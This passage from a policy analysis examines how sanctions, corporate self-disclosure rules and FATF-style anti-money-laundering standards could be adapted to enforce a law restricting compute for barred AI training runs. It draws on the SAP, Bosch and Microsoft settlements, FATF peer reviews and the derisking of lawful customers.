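Criminal cases follow a separate policy on corporate self-disclosure, which the Justice Department adopted in March 2026 as its first to apply across the whole department. It covers nearly all corporate crimes except some antitrust offenses, so a new compute crime would probably fall under it automatically. Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies To Export Control* (2026) notes that the policy already covers sanctions, export controls and material support for terrorists.

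Under the Department of Justice's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*, prosecutors will decline to charge a company that reports its misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, if there are no aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its profits from the misconduct. A company that cooperates and fixes the problem but narrowly misses the other conditions will usually get a non-prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors agree not to bring charges if it meets certain terms. Its fine will be 50 to 75 percent below the bottom of the federal sentencing guidelines range. The National Security Division, which handles sanctions and export crimes, previously offered a non-prosecution agreement as the normal reward for disclosure.

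In April 2026, three lawyers at Covington & Burling doubted that the division would be so generous in practice (Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van, 2026, *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures*). They counted only four public resolutions in the ten years of the division's earlier policies, and in two of those the organizations were mainly victims of fraud by their own employees. They also argued that companies may not report until they see the division decline ordinary cases, which it can't do if nobody reports them.

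Two months later, the division declined to prosecute Bosch over its sales to Huawei. The case was ordinary in Fagell and colleagues' sense, because Bosch had profited from the sales. Other companies had pointed out that the export rule might apply, but Bosch's compliance staff did not understand it well enough to give accurate advice. In its letter, the Department of Justice (2026) credited Bosch with reporting before the company had finished its own investigation and with adding 66 compliance employees.

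Bosch had to give up $11.4 million in profits and pay a BIS penalty of $36.2 million, but the agencies credited part of each payment against the other, so it owed about $36.2 million in all. That is half of the $72.4 million in sales that BIS (2026) reported, and about three times the profit. Seagate, which does not appear to have reported itself, paid a penalty in 2023, under the older guidelines, equal to 27 percent of the sales at issue. BIS has made changes since then, but a company that looked only at these two cases might conclude that staying silent was cheaper.

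Prosecutors may not have given up much in the Bosch case. Bosch maintained that its mistakes were not willful, and without willfulness there was no crime to charge. The letter also leaves prosecutors free to charge individuals, which is sensible but creates a conflict of interest inside companies, since the managers who decide whether to report a violation may have committed it. A compute law could require compliance staff to take suspected violations directly to the board, which would decide whether to report them and exclude any managers involved in the violation from that decision.

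The policy also leaves open how prosecutors would treat a company that had supplied compute for a forbidden training run. Severe harm is an aggravating circumstance, and prosecutors might decide that any help in training a dangerous model counts. Suppliers then couldn't rely on leniency for reporting these runs, which are the ones officials most need to hear about. Congress could promise that prosecutors would not charge a company that reported in time for officials to stop the run, provided no senior manager had knowingly taken part.

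### SAP's Iranian users

The SAP case is the closest precedent for cloud companies. The German software company reported its violations to the Justice Department, OFAC and BIS, and settled with all three in April 2021. According to the Justice Department's *SAP Admits to Thousands of Illegal Exports of its Software Products*, SAP and its partners released American software, upgrades and patches to users in Iran more than 20,000 times between 2010 and 2017. Most of the downloads went to 14 companies that SAP's resellers in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Germany and Malaysia knew were Iranian fronts. SAP's cloud subsidiaries also let about 2,360 users in Iran reach services on American servers.

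SAP had compliance staff and auditors, who found as early as 2006 that it did not check customers' internet addresses and so could not tell which country its software was going to. OFAC (2021) reports that audits in 2007, 2010 and 2014 found the same problem, and that the executive board heard about it in 2010. The American company that delivered the downloads could screen by location, but SAP did not introduce screening until 2015. SAP also failed to properly investigate whistleblowers' reports of Iranian front companies, though it later found that the reports were true. Some resellers advertised their Iranian connections on their websites.

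The cloud business had a different weakness. From 2011, SAP bought several American cloud companies and learned from checks before and after the purchases that some had no sanctions controls. It let them operate separately and left a small export team in the United States to supervise them. Some subsidiaries did not think they needed to comply, and the team got little help when it complained to headquarters. SAP did not adequately address these problems until September 2017.

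The Justice Department agreed not to prosecute SAP, which gave up $5.14 million in profits to the department and agreed to pay BIS $3.29 million. OFAC set its own settlement at $2.13 million but treated the larger payments to the other agencies as covering it. SAP also had to complete three audits in three years, and it spent more than $27 million on improving its compliance, over three times what it paid the agencies.

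SAP's base penalty depended heavily on whether OFAC classified the case as egregious. OFAC found that SAP had shown "reckless disregard" for sanctions and that some managers knew about the Iranian sales, yet it classified the case as non-egregious. This set the base penalty at $1.3 million, which OFAC then increased because of the aggravating factors. If OFAC had classified the case as egregious, the base penalty would have been $28 million, half of the $56 million maximum, even with the disclosure.

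Such leniency may be justified because it helps officials learn about violations they might never have found. But it makes the reward hard to predict, because the four general factors could have supported either result. A compute law could define an egregious case more precisely, for example as one in which a senior manager knew who the customer was or ignored a written warning for more than a week.

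Microsoft's 2023 settlements with OFAC and BIS also concerned sales through resellers. Some resellers had not given Microsoft full information about the final customers, who included sanctioned Russian companies and users in Crimea, Cuba, Iran and Syria. Microsoft reported the sales and settled for about $2.98 million with OFAC and about $624,000 with BIS. BIS credited about $276,000 because of the OFAC settlement, so Microsoft owed about $3.3 million in all.

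### Does credit reward good behavior or good paperwork?

The main argument for giving credit is that suppliers hold evidence officials cannot get any other way. The cloud company has the billing records, and the reseller may have emails that identify the real customer. BIS (2024) reported that disclosures of significant violations rose by nearly 30 percent in the year after it announced its new policies, and useful tips from industry rose by nearly 20 percent. The policies may have caused these increases, but the US government was also adding export controls in those years, so companies may have had more violations to report.

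Tips about other companies could be especially valuable in enforcing a law on compute. A barred project that fails one provider's checks will probably try another, and the first provider may be the only one that knows about the failed attempt. BIS can already reduce a company's penalty if its earlier tips led to enforcement against someone else.

One objection is that companies will build programs to impress officials rather than to catch violations. SAP's sales continued for years despite its audits because the company did not act on them. It was fair for OFAC to count the audits against SAP, but a company that never audits itself has no reports for officials to use against it. A compute law could address this by requiring large providers to undergo audits and giving them a fixed time, such as 30 days, to correct what the auditors find. An audit would then count as evidence of recklessness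 only if the company missed the deadline.

Credit may also favor large firms. SAP could afford to spend $27 million on compliance, but a reseller that earns $1 million on its biggest contract could not. OFAC and BIS partly allow for this by expecting more of large, experienced companies. But the reseller would still struggle to pay lawyers to investigate a violation and prepare a full disclosure. A short government form and free screening software would help small suppliers more than a larger penalty discount.

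If penalties stay high after disclosure, companies may stop reporting violations. Exyte, which designs and builds chip factories, paid $1.5 million after disclosing its violations, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). The maximum penalty was more than $5 million. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke warns that companies may prefer to handle violations internally if the government becomes more aggressive toward those that report. But a supplier that kept all its profit after reporting would have little reason to check its customers. Confiscating the profit and adding a modest fine seems a reasonable compromise.

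### What a compute program would have to contain

OFAC's 2019 *Framework for OFAC Compliance Commitments* divides a good program into five parts. The table pairs each part with a failure at SAP or Bosch and lists what that part could require of a cloud company under a compute law.

| Part of the framework | What went wrong | Possible requirement for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Management commitment | SAP's board heard about the missing location checks in 2010, and SAP introduced them in 2015 | A named executive can suspend any account, and sales managers cannot overrule the decision |
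| Risk assessment | SAP let the cloud companies it bought keep operating despite their weak controls | Review resellers and newly acquired companies before they take large orders |
| Internal controls | SAP did not screen downloads by location | Add up the chips in related accounts and send an alert before they pass the legal threshold |
| Testing and auditing | Repeated audits at SAP found the same gap | Hire outsiders to pose as a front company and try to rent a cluster |
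| Training | Bosch's compliance staff gave poor advice on the export rule | Teach sales staff and engineers which signs to report, and to whom |

Location screening deserves less weight for compute than it had in SAP's case. OFAC had also faulted two cryptocurrency companies, BitPay and BitGo, for lacking it, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SAP Enforcement Action Underscores Importance of Ensuring Compliance Programs Address Considerations* (2021). Screening catches users who make no effort to hide, but a barred project could log in through a server in another country. The project could not easily disguise how many chips it was using, so the alert on total chips is the more important control.

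A compute law would also need much faster reporting than sanctions law does. Suppose the cloud company in the invented example discovers on day 10 that its customer is a front. If it reports the next day, officials have 16 days before the run passes the draft treaty's limit. If it spends two months investigating internally before it reports, it may still qualify for OFAC's full discount, but the run will have passed the limit. A compute law could give the full discount only to a supplier that suspended the account and reported within, say, 72 hours, with smaller discounts for later reports. The supplier should also have to preserve its records and any saved copies of the model, so that suspending the account does not destroy evidence.

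Compulsory reporting could accidentally reduce the credit a company gets for coming forward. Under the Justice Department's policy, a company already required to report its misconduct qualifies only for the lower tier of credit, according to McDermott's *DOJ further incentivizes corporate self-disclosures in first uniform policy*. If Congress required cloud companies to report suspicious customers, as bills such as the Cloud Security Act might lead it to do, it should specify that a company that reports promptly still earns full credit for any violation of its own.

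### A defense or a discount?

Under American sanctions law, a good compliance program reduces the penalty but does not excuse the violation. Under Britain's Bribery Act of 2010, a company charged with failing to prevent bribery can avoid conviction by proving that it had adequate procedures. A complete defense gives companies a stronger reason to invest in compliance, but also to produce manuals that only look impressive. A court might also have to judge a whole compliance department to decide a case about one customer.

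A compliance program should not be a defense to the criminal offense. If the sales director knows that the customer is the Shanghai project and hides the name, the company's training courses do not make her less guilty, though prosecutors could consider them when deciding whether to charge the company too. If nobody at the company knew or was willfully blind, the company has not committed the crime and does not need the defense.

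For the civil penalty, by contrast, Congress could protect a supplier that proved it had completed a short list of steps for the customer in question: identifying the owners, getting a signed statement about the final user, adding up the chips and resolving every alert. If the law used a "reason to know" standard, a supplier that had made every reasonable check would not be liable anyway, but the list would tell small companies in advance which checks were enough. The cloud company deceived by forged ownership records would owe nothing. The company whose manager ignored the analyst's report would get no protection, however good its written program was, because it had left an alert unresolved.

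## Could anti-money-laundering standards be a model for checking compute customers worldwide?

Even if every American supplier checks its customers, a barred AI project can rent chips in a country where suppliers don't. Governments have long had the same problem with banks. Their main response is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, reviews how well countries apply them and publicly names those with serious weaknesses.

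### How FATF's standards become law

The G7 created FATF in 1989, as Egan and Heim recount. It now has about 40 members, including the United States, China, Malaysia and Singapore. Nine regional bodies apply the same standards to other countries, so the network covers 205 countries and territories.

The standards include 40 Recommendations. These are not a treaty and do not bind anyone directly, so each country has to pass its own laws to carry them out. The main U.S. law is the Bank Secrecy Act, which the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) enforces.

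Five of the duties that these laws place on banks would be useful for compute:

- Identification: the bank verifies who the customer is and who owns or controls it. One US definition of an owner covers anyone who holds at least 25 percent of a company or has substantial control over it. Unlike OFAC's 50 percent rule, it covers a person who runs a shell company but owns little of it.
- Records: the bank keeps customer and transaction records for at least five years.
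- Suspicious-activity reports: the bank tells a national financial intelligence unit about suspicious customers, without warning them. In 2023, the Egmont Group, through which these units share information, had 166 members.
- Targeted sanctions: the bank freezes the assets of people and groups on UN terrorism and weapons lists.
- Payment details: the names of the sender and recipient accompany a transfer from one bank to the next. The version for cryptocurrency firms is called the Travel Rule.

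A compute version of the Travel Rule could help with resale. In the invented example, the cloud company knows the Singapore reseller but not the reseller's customer. The rule would require the reseller to send the cloud company the names of the shell company and its owners before the rental began. The cloud company would pass them to the data-center operator, so all three could check the same names against the official list. But if the reseller accepted forged ownership records, all three would be checking false names.

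### How does a peer review work?

FATF enforces its standards mainly through peer reviews, which it calls mutual evaluations. The October 2024 procedures from FATF (2024), which it has since amended, set out these steps:

1. At least 18 months before FATF's members discuss the final report, the country and FATF's staff agree on a timetable.
2. About seven months before a visit to the country, FATF appoints five or six assessors, mainly from other members' governments. They include experts in law, finance and law enforcement. The country describes its laws and risks, and other governments describe how well it has cooperated with them.
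3. Six months before the visit, the assessors share a draft list of the areas they will examine most closely. Reviewers from other countries have two weeks to comment.
4. The assessors visit the country to meet officials and businesses.
5. They write a report, which FATF's members discuss and adopt at a plenary meeting. Each meeting normally covers only two or three reports.

The assessors grade each country on technical compliance and effectiveness. Technical compliance means having the laws and institutions that the Recommendations call for. It has four ratings, according to the Institute for Financial Integrity: compliant (no shortcomings), largely compliant (minor ones), partially compliant (moderate ones) and non-compliant (major ones). Effectiveness means how well the system works, which the assessors judge against 11 outcomes, such as whether the country prosecutes money launderers.

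A country can do well on technical compliance and badly on effectiveness. According to AML Intelligence, a trade publication, only 43 percent of FATF countries and 14 percent of members of the regional bodies achieved high or substantial effectiveness in the last round of reviews.

After the review, a country has three years to fix its problems, according to FATF (2022). If it fails, FATF may criticize it publicly. Through a separate process, FATF can put countries with strategic weaknesses on one of two lists. Countries on the "gray list" have agreed to an action plan and are under extra monitoring, but FATF does not ask others to restrict business with them. For countries on the "blacklist", it calls for extra checks on customers or for stronger countermeasures.

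On October 30, 2026, FATF took Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off its gray list. It left the blacklist unchanged, with countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and extra checks for Burma, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) report in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* that Vietnam stayed on the gray list with a warning about slow reform.

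This process is far too slow to stop a particular training run. Under the ordinary timetable, four and a half years may pass between planning a review and the end of the period for fixing problems. The hypothetical project would reach the draft treaty's limit in 27 days. Peer review could help only by making sure that the country's officials could find and cut off a project before one arrived.

### Does the gray list put pressure on countries?

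The gray list imposes no penalty, but banks and investors may avoid a listed country to limit their own risk. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated how much money a listed country loses. Its main analysis covered 81 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, and FATF had gray-listed 28 of them.

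Investment also depends on interest rates, commodity prices and a country's credit rating, so Kida and Paetzold had to separate the effect of gray-listing from those of many other factors. They began with 2,842 possible control variables and used lasso, a machine-learning method that drops variables that add little to a prediction. They ran it once to find variables that predicted capital flows and once to find variables that predicted gray-listing, then controlled for both sets.

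They found that gray-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of quarterly GDP (95 percent confidence interval of about 4.6 to 10.5 percent), measured from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after. With a window of one quarter on each side, the estimate fell to 4.8 percent. Gray-listing observations made up only about 0.7 percent of the sample, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

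Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a working paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, found a smaller effect. They estimated that banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. They also compared flows just before and just after FATF published its decisions, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Their estimates are meant to exclude money that investors withdrew earlier, during the review, which may partly explain the smaller effect. Countries that left the list recovered only 40 to 70 percent of what they had lost.

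The two papers imply that a country producing $400 billion a year, roughly the size of Malaysia's economy, would lose between $1.3 billion and $7.6 billion a quarter, far more than the $10 million rental in the invented example. If a compute list had even a small fraction of this effect, a government would have a strong reason to police its resellers.

Kida and Paetzold cite mixed results. A 2009 study of 38 tax havens found little effect, while a 2016 study of bank messages found that the number of payments sent to listed countries fell by 7 to 10 percent. The evidence comes mostly from emerging and developing economies, where Lagarda and Verastegui found that the losses were concentrated, so it is weak evidence of whether a list would put pressure on the United States or China, where the most advanced AI developers are.

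### How much criminal money does the system catch?

Lagarda and Verastegui measured the pressure on countries, not whether it reduced crime, and the evidence on that is discouraging. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze less than 1 percent, and probably about 0.2 percent, of laundered criminal money worldwide. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2016 that EU countries confiscated about 1.1 percent of criminal profits.

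These estimates are old, and they are uncertain because nobody knows how much criminal money there is. They also leave out crimes people did not commit because the profits would have been too hard to hide, and cases police solved using bank records. But they suggest that most criminal money gets past the controls.

A success rate of about 1 percent would be much worse for compute controls than for anti-money-laundering rules. Seizing 1 percent of drug money at least takes that money from criminals, but a ban on dangerous models fails if a single project finishes training one. Checks on compute customers would therefore have to catch nearly every large training run, and no country has caught that large a share of dirty money.

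Financial-crime compliance is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite estimates from LexisNexis Risk Solutions that financial institutions spent $274.1 billion on it in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States. LexisNexis sells compliance products, so it has an interest in the subject. By comparison, the 2024 US budget set aside $229 million for FinCEN, so private companies pay for most of the system.

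Enforcement affects how seriously companies take such rules. Between 1972 and 1985, American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements, and many banks ignored them. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports. It also led customers to hide their transactions more carefully, for example by splitting them up, as Ratzlaf did.

### What happened when FATF added cryptocurrency firms?

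The best precedent for extending the system to compute is cryptocurrency, another technical industry whose customers can easily cross borders. FATF changed its Recommendations to cover crypto firms in October 2018 and added detailed rules in June 2019. FATF (2026) reports that, of the 149 countries and territories assessed against these standards by April 2026, one was compliant, 51 largely compliant, 64 partially compliant and 33 non-compliant.

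The table compares what governments told FATF in a 2026 survey with what FATF's reviewers found. The two groups of countries overlap but are not the same.

| Test | Result | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has assessed the risks from crypto | 124 of 145 | Governments |
| Assesses the risks and acts on them adequately | 48 of 149 | Reviewers |
| Has licensed or registered a crypto firm | 76 of 130 | Governments |
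| Has adequate licensing or registration rules | 59 of 149 | Reviewers |
| Has passed a Travel Rule law | 91 of 109 | Governments |
| Has taken action to supervise or enforce that law | 36 of 91 | Governments |

The survey probably overstates progress. Another 58 countries and territories did not respond, and FATF assumes they made no progress. The 91 with a Travel Rule law make up only 44 percent of the whole network, seven years after FATF adopted the rule for crypto.

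Some governments ban crypto firms instead of regulating them. Of the 21 that reported a complete ban, 16 had taken action against firms operating illegally. The other five may have no illegal firms, or may not have looked for them. A country that claims to have no large AI clusters may likewise not have looked, so a compute agreement should require even that country to search for them.

FATF's standards are also hard to apply to crypto services that run on software without an obvious owner. Only two of the 142 governments that answered this part of the survey had licensed or registered one. Networks that pool chips from many small owners could create a similar gap for compute, although slow connections make them less suitable for large training runs.

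### Proposals for checking compute customers

Egan and Heim made an early and detailed proposal in 2023 that the US government require compute providers to identify any customer whose use would pass a fixed number of operations. They suggested an initial threshold equal to the amount used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, which by their figures cost about $50 million to train. Few customers would have needed checks, and they expected the cost to be low.

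The provider would verify the customer's company registration, directors and owners, ask what the compute was for, and investigate anyone the customer was subletting it to. It would report customers that matched a government description of high risk, for example because the source of their money was unexplained. It would also count each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at points such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold without passing the checks, the provider would cut off its access.

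This scheme would cover many more customers if it used the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. At $2 per chip-hour, a project could reach that limit for about $2.6 million. In the invented example, the warnings would come on day 14 and day 22, leaving five days between the second warning and the limit. A check before the rental begins would be safer, and Egan and Heim point out that providers usually negotiate such large orders in advance.

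A project could avoid the warnings by splitting its order. If three companies each rented it 667 H100s, each would see only a third of the total, too little to trigger the 50 percent warning. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information, although US antitrust law may restrict this. They mention private set intersection, which lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists. This technique would not help if the project used a different shell company for each provider, unless the providers also compared the owners of their customers.

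The Commerce Department proposed a broader rule in January 2024. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, it would have required American cloud infrastructure companies and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programs. It would also have let the department restrict malicious hackers' access to American cloud services. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* adds that companies would have had to report foreign customers' transactions that could help train large models for cyberattacks, and that violations would have carried civil and criminal penalties.

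Egan and Heim would have checked only the largest users, but the Commerce proposal covered foreign customers of every size, so it applied to many small suppliers. The trade group i2Coalition noted in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that most of its members were small or medium-sized businesses. Yet the proposal did not require checks on American customers, so a developer in Ohio could have rented any amount of compute without being checked.

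The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalized the rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. By then the government had revoked the 2023 executive order that called for the reports on AI training. The identification programs came from a January 2021 order, so revoking the 2023 order did not remove their legal basis.

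Heim and colleagues developed the idea in their 2024 paper, arguing that cloud providers could keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules. More recently, BIS has told data centers to investigate their customers under § 744.24, and the Cloud Security Act would require American cloud companies to carry out some checks. None of these measures would set a standard for suppliers in Malaysia or Singapore to apply to all their customers. Egan and Heim proposed an intergovernmental body like FATF to set one.

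### Is compute easier to check than money?

One advantage of compute is that far fewer organizations control large AI clusters than fall under FATF's standards, which cover banks, lawyers, accountants, estate agents and dealers in precious metals, among others. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, most of which did not hold AI chips. That count is out of date, and it leaves out smaller sites that could still hold the 2,000 chips in the invented example.

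A supplier can also tell from chip-hours how large a training run could be, whereas a bank cannot tell from the size of a payment whether the money is criminal. A training run takes weeks, while a payment may take seconds, so a supplier that discovers a problem after the run has started can often still stop it.

Resale removes some of these advantages, since the company that counts the chips may not know who is using them. Shell companies make users even harder to identify. Egan and Heim hoped that an American register of company owners, due to open in January 2024, would help expose these companies. But in March 2025, FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners.

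Confidentiality normally prevents providers from inspecting workloads, so a compute regime would have to rely on identity, chip-hours and patterns of use. This information is enough to enforce a numerical limit if someone can add up a customer's use across all its accounts. A national compute office could do this by collecting reports from every large supplier, much as a financial intelligence unit combines reports from different banks. The office would need strict rules on who could see the sensitive commercial information it held.

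The most serious problem is a country that refuses to join. FATF can put pressure on outsiders because most countries need access to foreign banks. Egan and Heim suggest that the United States could similarly threaten to withhold chips. As with secondary sanctions, that threat would have less effect on a country that already had enough of them. China would be the hardest case because it makes its own AI chips. It belongs to FATF, but it might not let foreign officials review its AI industry.

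### What would reviewers test?

A compute review could copy FATF's division between technical compliance and effectiveness. The table sketches what reviewers might examine.

| Part of the regime | Does the law provide for it? | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | The duty covers resellers and data-center operators as well as cloud companies | Testers posing as a shell company try to rent 800 H100s |
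| Counting compute | The law explains how to add up linked accounts and sites | Reviewers compare bills with chip deliveries and power use |
| Resale | Resellers must pass on the final user's name | Reviewers choose ten rentals and trace each to a real user |
| Reporting | Suppliers must report suspicious orders to a national office within 72 hours | The office notices that three suppliers are each serving a third of a test order |
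| Shutdown | Officials can order a supplier to suspend an account at once | In a drill, the supplier cuts off access within a day |
| Punishment | Knowingly supplying a barred project is a crime | Officials have inspected suppliers and penalized violations |

Undercover tests would be especially useful. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies. In nearly half of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they did not ask for any identity documents, even though FATF's standards had existed for two decades. Interviews with officials during a one-off visit might not have revealed these failures.

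The shutdown drill should count for more than any other test, because a country with excellent laws would still fail if its officials needed five weeks to get an order approved. A country that can cut off suspicious accounts quickly might stop most runs in time, even if its customer checks are imperfect.

Reviews would also have to be more frequent than FATF's six-year cycle, because in six years a country could go from having no AI data centers to hosting some of the largest. Reviewers could visit countries with large clusters every year and check the others mainly through chip-sales records. If a country failed its review, suppliers elsewhere could first apply extra checks to its resellers. If it still refused to act, chip-exporting countries could stop new deliveries.

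The United States and China might each refuse to let the other's officials inspect its data centers. Assessors from countries that both trusted could inspect them instead, without seeing any customer's code. They could count the chips, examine a sample of customer files and watch a shutdown drill. But neither country would accept this unless it believed the assessors' findings about the other, and FATF has never had to settle a dispute in which each side feared the other was secretly building a dangerous AI.

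## How can lawful users keep access to compute?

Heavy penalties for supplying a barred AI project may also lead suppliers to refuse universities, hospitals and startups if they cannot tell whether these customers are fronts. Banks and websites have turned away many lawful customers because of sanctions and terrorism laws. Governments have responded with exceptions and licenses, some of which could work for compute.

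### Why suppliers refuse lawful customers

Suppose a small laboratory wants the $384 rental described earlier, eight H100s for a day. At the 30 percent profit margin assumed for the $10 million rental, the cloud company would earn about $115, but under a copy of IEEPA's civil tier it would risk a $377,700 penalty. A company that cared only about money would refuse the laboratory if it thought the chance of paying the penalty was above about 1 in 3,300. Even if it thought the risk was lower, it might refuse because two hours spent checking the laboratory's owners could cost more than $115.

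Banks face the same problem with charities. Jenkins, writing for an association of sanctions specialists, reports that checking nonprofits that send money to high-risk countries often costs banks more than they earn from those customers. InterAction's *Derisking Policy and Financial Access Issues* reports that banks, fearing fines and lost licenses, have dropped whole categories of customers, a practice called derisking. According to CSIS's *Mitigating Financial Access Challenges*, regulators blame concerns about profit for this as much as law or policy, while banks complain of unclear instructions and little incentive to serve nonprofits. If both are partly right, a compute law would need clear, inexpensive checks.

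Surveys have measured the effect on charities. Charity & Security Network's *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* found in 2017 that two-thirds of American nonprofits working abroad had trouble with financial services. The most common problems were delayed transfers and higher fees, according to Thomson Reuters, which describes delays of weeks or months, including one that disrupted a winter aid program in Afghanistan. Civil Society's *Most aid charities' bank accounts impacted by counter-terrorism regulations, finds report* (2018) reports a British survey of 34 charities in which four-fifths had trouble with banks and a seventh had lost accounts.

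Muslim charities appear to have more trouble with banks than other charities do. Devex's *Debanking has spurred armed groups to storm charities, says new report* reports that, among Muslim-led charities that answered another survey, 68 percent had difficulty opening accounts and 42 percent had lost banking services completely. Spencer and Alderson (2025) also found that derisking falls disproportionately on local groups, especially women-led and Muslim ones. Charities with problems may be more likely to answer such surveys, so the percentages could be too high. Still, if cloud companies behaved like banks, foreign researchers and small laboratories would probably lose access to compute before large corporations did.

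Refusals also affect ordinary internet users. *Digital Discrimination of Users in Sanctioned States* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2024) reports that 546 of 10,000 popular web domains blocked users in Cuba, 88 percent of them without explaining why. *How Geoblocking Limits Digital Access in Sanctioned States* (Oppenheimer, Ablove and Ensafi, 2024) attributes much of this blocking to website operators who find sanctions hard to apply to digital services and so block risky countries voluntarily. In Iran, according to the Internet Society, lack of access to secure tools has pushed people toward free and unsafe ones. Lawful compute customers might likewise move to less careful suppliers, where officials would have more trouble spotting a barred project among the lawful ones.

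A compute law could require large providers to tell customers why they were refused and let them respond, unless officials have asked for secrecy.

### Exceptions in the material-support law

The material-support definition leaves out medicine and religious materials, but courts read the medicine exception narrowly. In *United States v. Farhane* (2011), the Second Circuit upheld the conviction of a Florida doctor who had agreed to treat wounded al-Qaeda fighters. The court held that the exception covers supplying medicine itself but not offering medical services. If Congress copied the exception unchanged into a compute law, a company that sent antibiotics to a barred project would be protected, but one that rented it chips for drug research would not.

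The law also lets the secretary of state, with the attorney general's agreement, approve training, expert advice or personnel for a listed group, provided the support could not be used for terrorism. This is the main legal route for the kind of peaceful teaching the plaintiffs in *Holder* wanted to provide. Few approvals, if any, are publicly known. A compute law that required a senior official to approve each exception might leave hospitals and researchers waiting a long time for access.

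### General licenses and humanitarian aid

Sanctions law has a more practical tool, the general license, which is a published authorization that lets anyone carry out a defined kind of otherwise forbidden transaction without applying. A specific license covers one applicant, after officials review the request. The general license saves time, and banks worried about violating sanctions can use it to confirm that a transaction is legal.

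UN sanctions long lacked a standard humanitarian exception. Countries imposing asset freezes had to follow rules that varied by sanctions program, and standing exceptions existed only for Somalia, Afghanistan and Haiti, according to *Treasury Department Implements Security Council Resolution Establishing a Humanitarian Carveout*. On December 9, 2022, the Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, which exempts humanitarian aid and other support for basic human needs from UN asset freezes. The United States and Ireland led the work on the resolution, and the United States became the first country to implement it eleven days after its adoption, according to the U.S. Treasury's *United States Becomes First Country to Implement New Humanitarian Resolution* (2022).

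OFAC did so by issuing or amending general licenses for four kinds of activity:

- official business of the US government
- official business of certain international organizations
- humanitarian and some other work by nongovernmental organizations
- food, medicine, medical devices, and parts and software updates for those devices, for personal, non-commercial use

The licenses go further than the UN resolution required because they also cover American sanctions programs with no UN counterpart, as Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *US Becomes First UN Member State to Implement and Exceed Requirements* points out. Charities whose projects the licenses don't cover can apply for a specific license, and OFAC gives humanitarian applications priority.

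Some governments feared that listed groups would divert the aid. Two years later, the International Peace Institute's *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action* (2024) found no reported evidence of this, though diversion in a war zone can easily go unreported. The Council at first limited the exception to two years for the sanctions on ISIS and al-Qaeda, but made it permanent in December 2024, as the institute had recommended.

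Section 2339B contains no exception for people who hold an OFAC license, so a charity could comply with its license and still worry about prosecution for material support. A compute law should make a license issued under it a defense to both the crime and the civil penalty.

### General License D-2 and cloud services for Iran

The existing license most similar to one for compute covers internet services for Iranians. OFAC issued *General License D-2* in September 2022, partly to help Iranians get around government censorship, and moved its terms into § 560.540 of the Iran regulations in May 2024. The section authorizes services such as chat, email, video calls and online learning, as well as cloud services that support these or any other transaction the regulations allow.

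Under OFAC's final rule of May 2024, the license does not cover a service if the supplier knows or has reason to know that it is intended for the Iranian government or another blocked party, although the government may use free services that are open to anyone. The license also does not cover hosting websites for businesses in Iran.

A cloud company often serves Iranians through another company's app. OFAC (2024) says the cloud company must check, using information it has in the ordinary course of business, that its direct customer is not blocked and that the customer's product fits an authorized category. If the product is a news site or a tool for avoiding censorship, the cloud company generally does not have to investigate each Iranian user. If the product is payroll software, the cloud company must check whether supporting it is legal. These rules suit cloud companies because they require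 checks on customers and products, which the companies can identify, rather than on the contents of each workload.

The license also limits computing speed. Since June 2024, it has covered laptops and tablets only up to one "weighted teraflop," according to OFAC's *Publication and Update of the List of Services, Software, and Hardware* (2024). OFAC worried that people would connect many fast machines to make a powerful computer. But the limit applies to each machine, so a buyer can still connect a larger number of slower ones. For AI chips, a limit on each customer's total computing speed would work better.

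American rules on cloud services for Russia are narrower. From September 2024, OFAC barred Americans from providing cloud services and technical support for certain software to people in Russia, but a general license kept chat, email and similar services legal, according to Orrick's *Sweeping New US Sanctions and Export Controls Intensify Pressure on Russia* (2024). BIS restricted exports of some of the same software, with exceptions for users such as organizations that work exclusively in medicine or agriculture, according to Kelley Drye's *United States Expands Sanctions and Export Controls on Russia*. The word "exclusively" makes such an exception harder to abuse, but a university hospital that also teaches engineering might not qualify.

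### Does IEEPA protect compute as information?

Some transactions need no license because IEEPA does not let the president regulate them. Congress added an exemption for informational materials in 1988, after the government seized magazines and books from countries under embargo. In 1994, it extended the exemption to materials in any format or medium. The president may not restrict the import or export of these materials "directly or indirectly."

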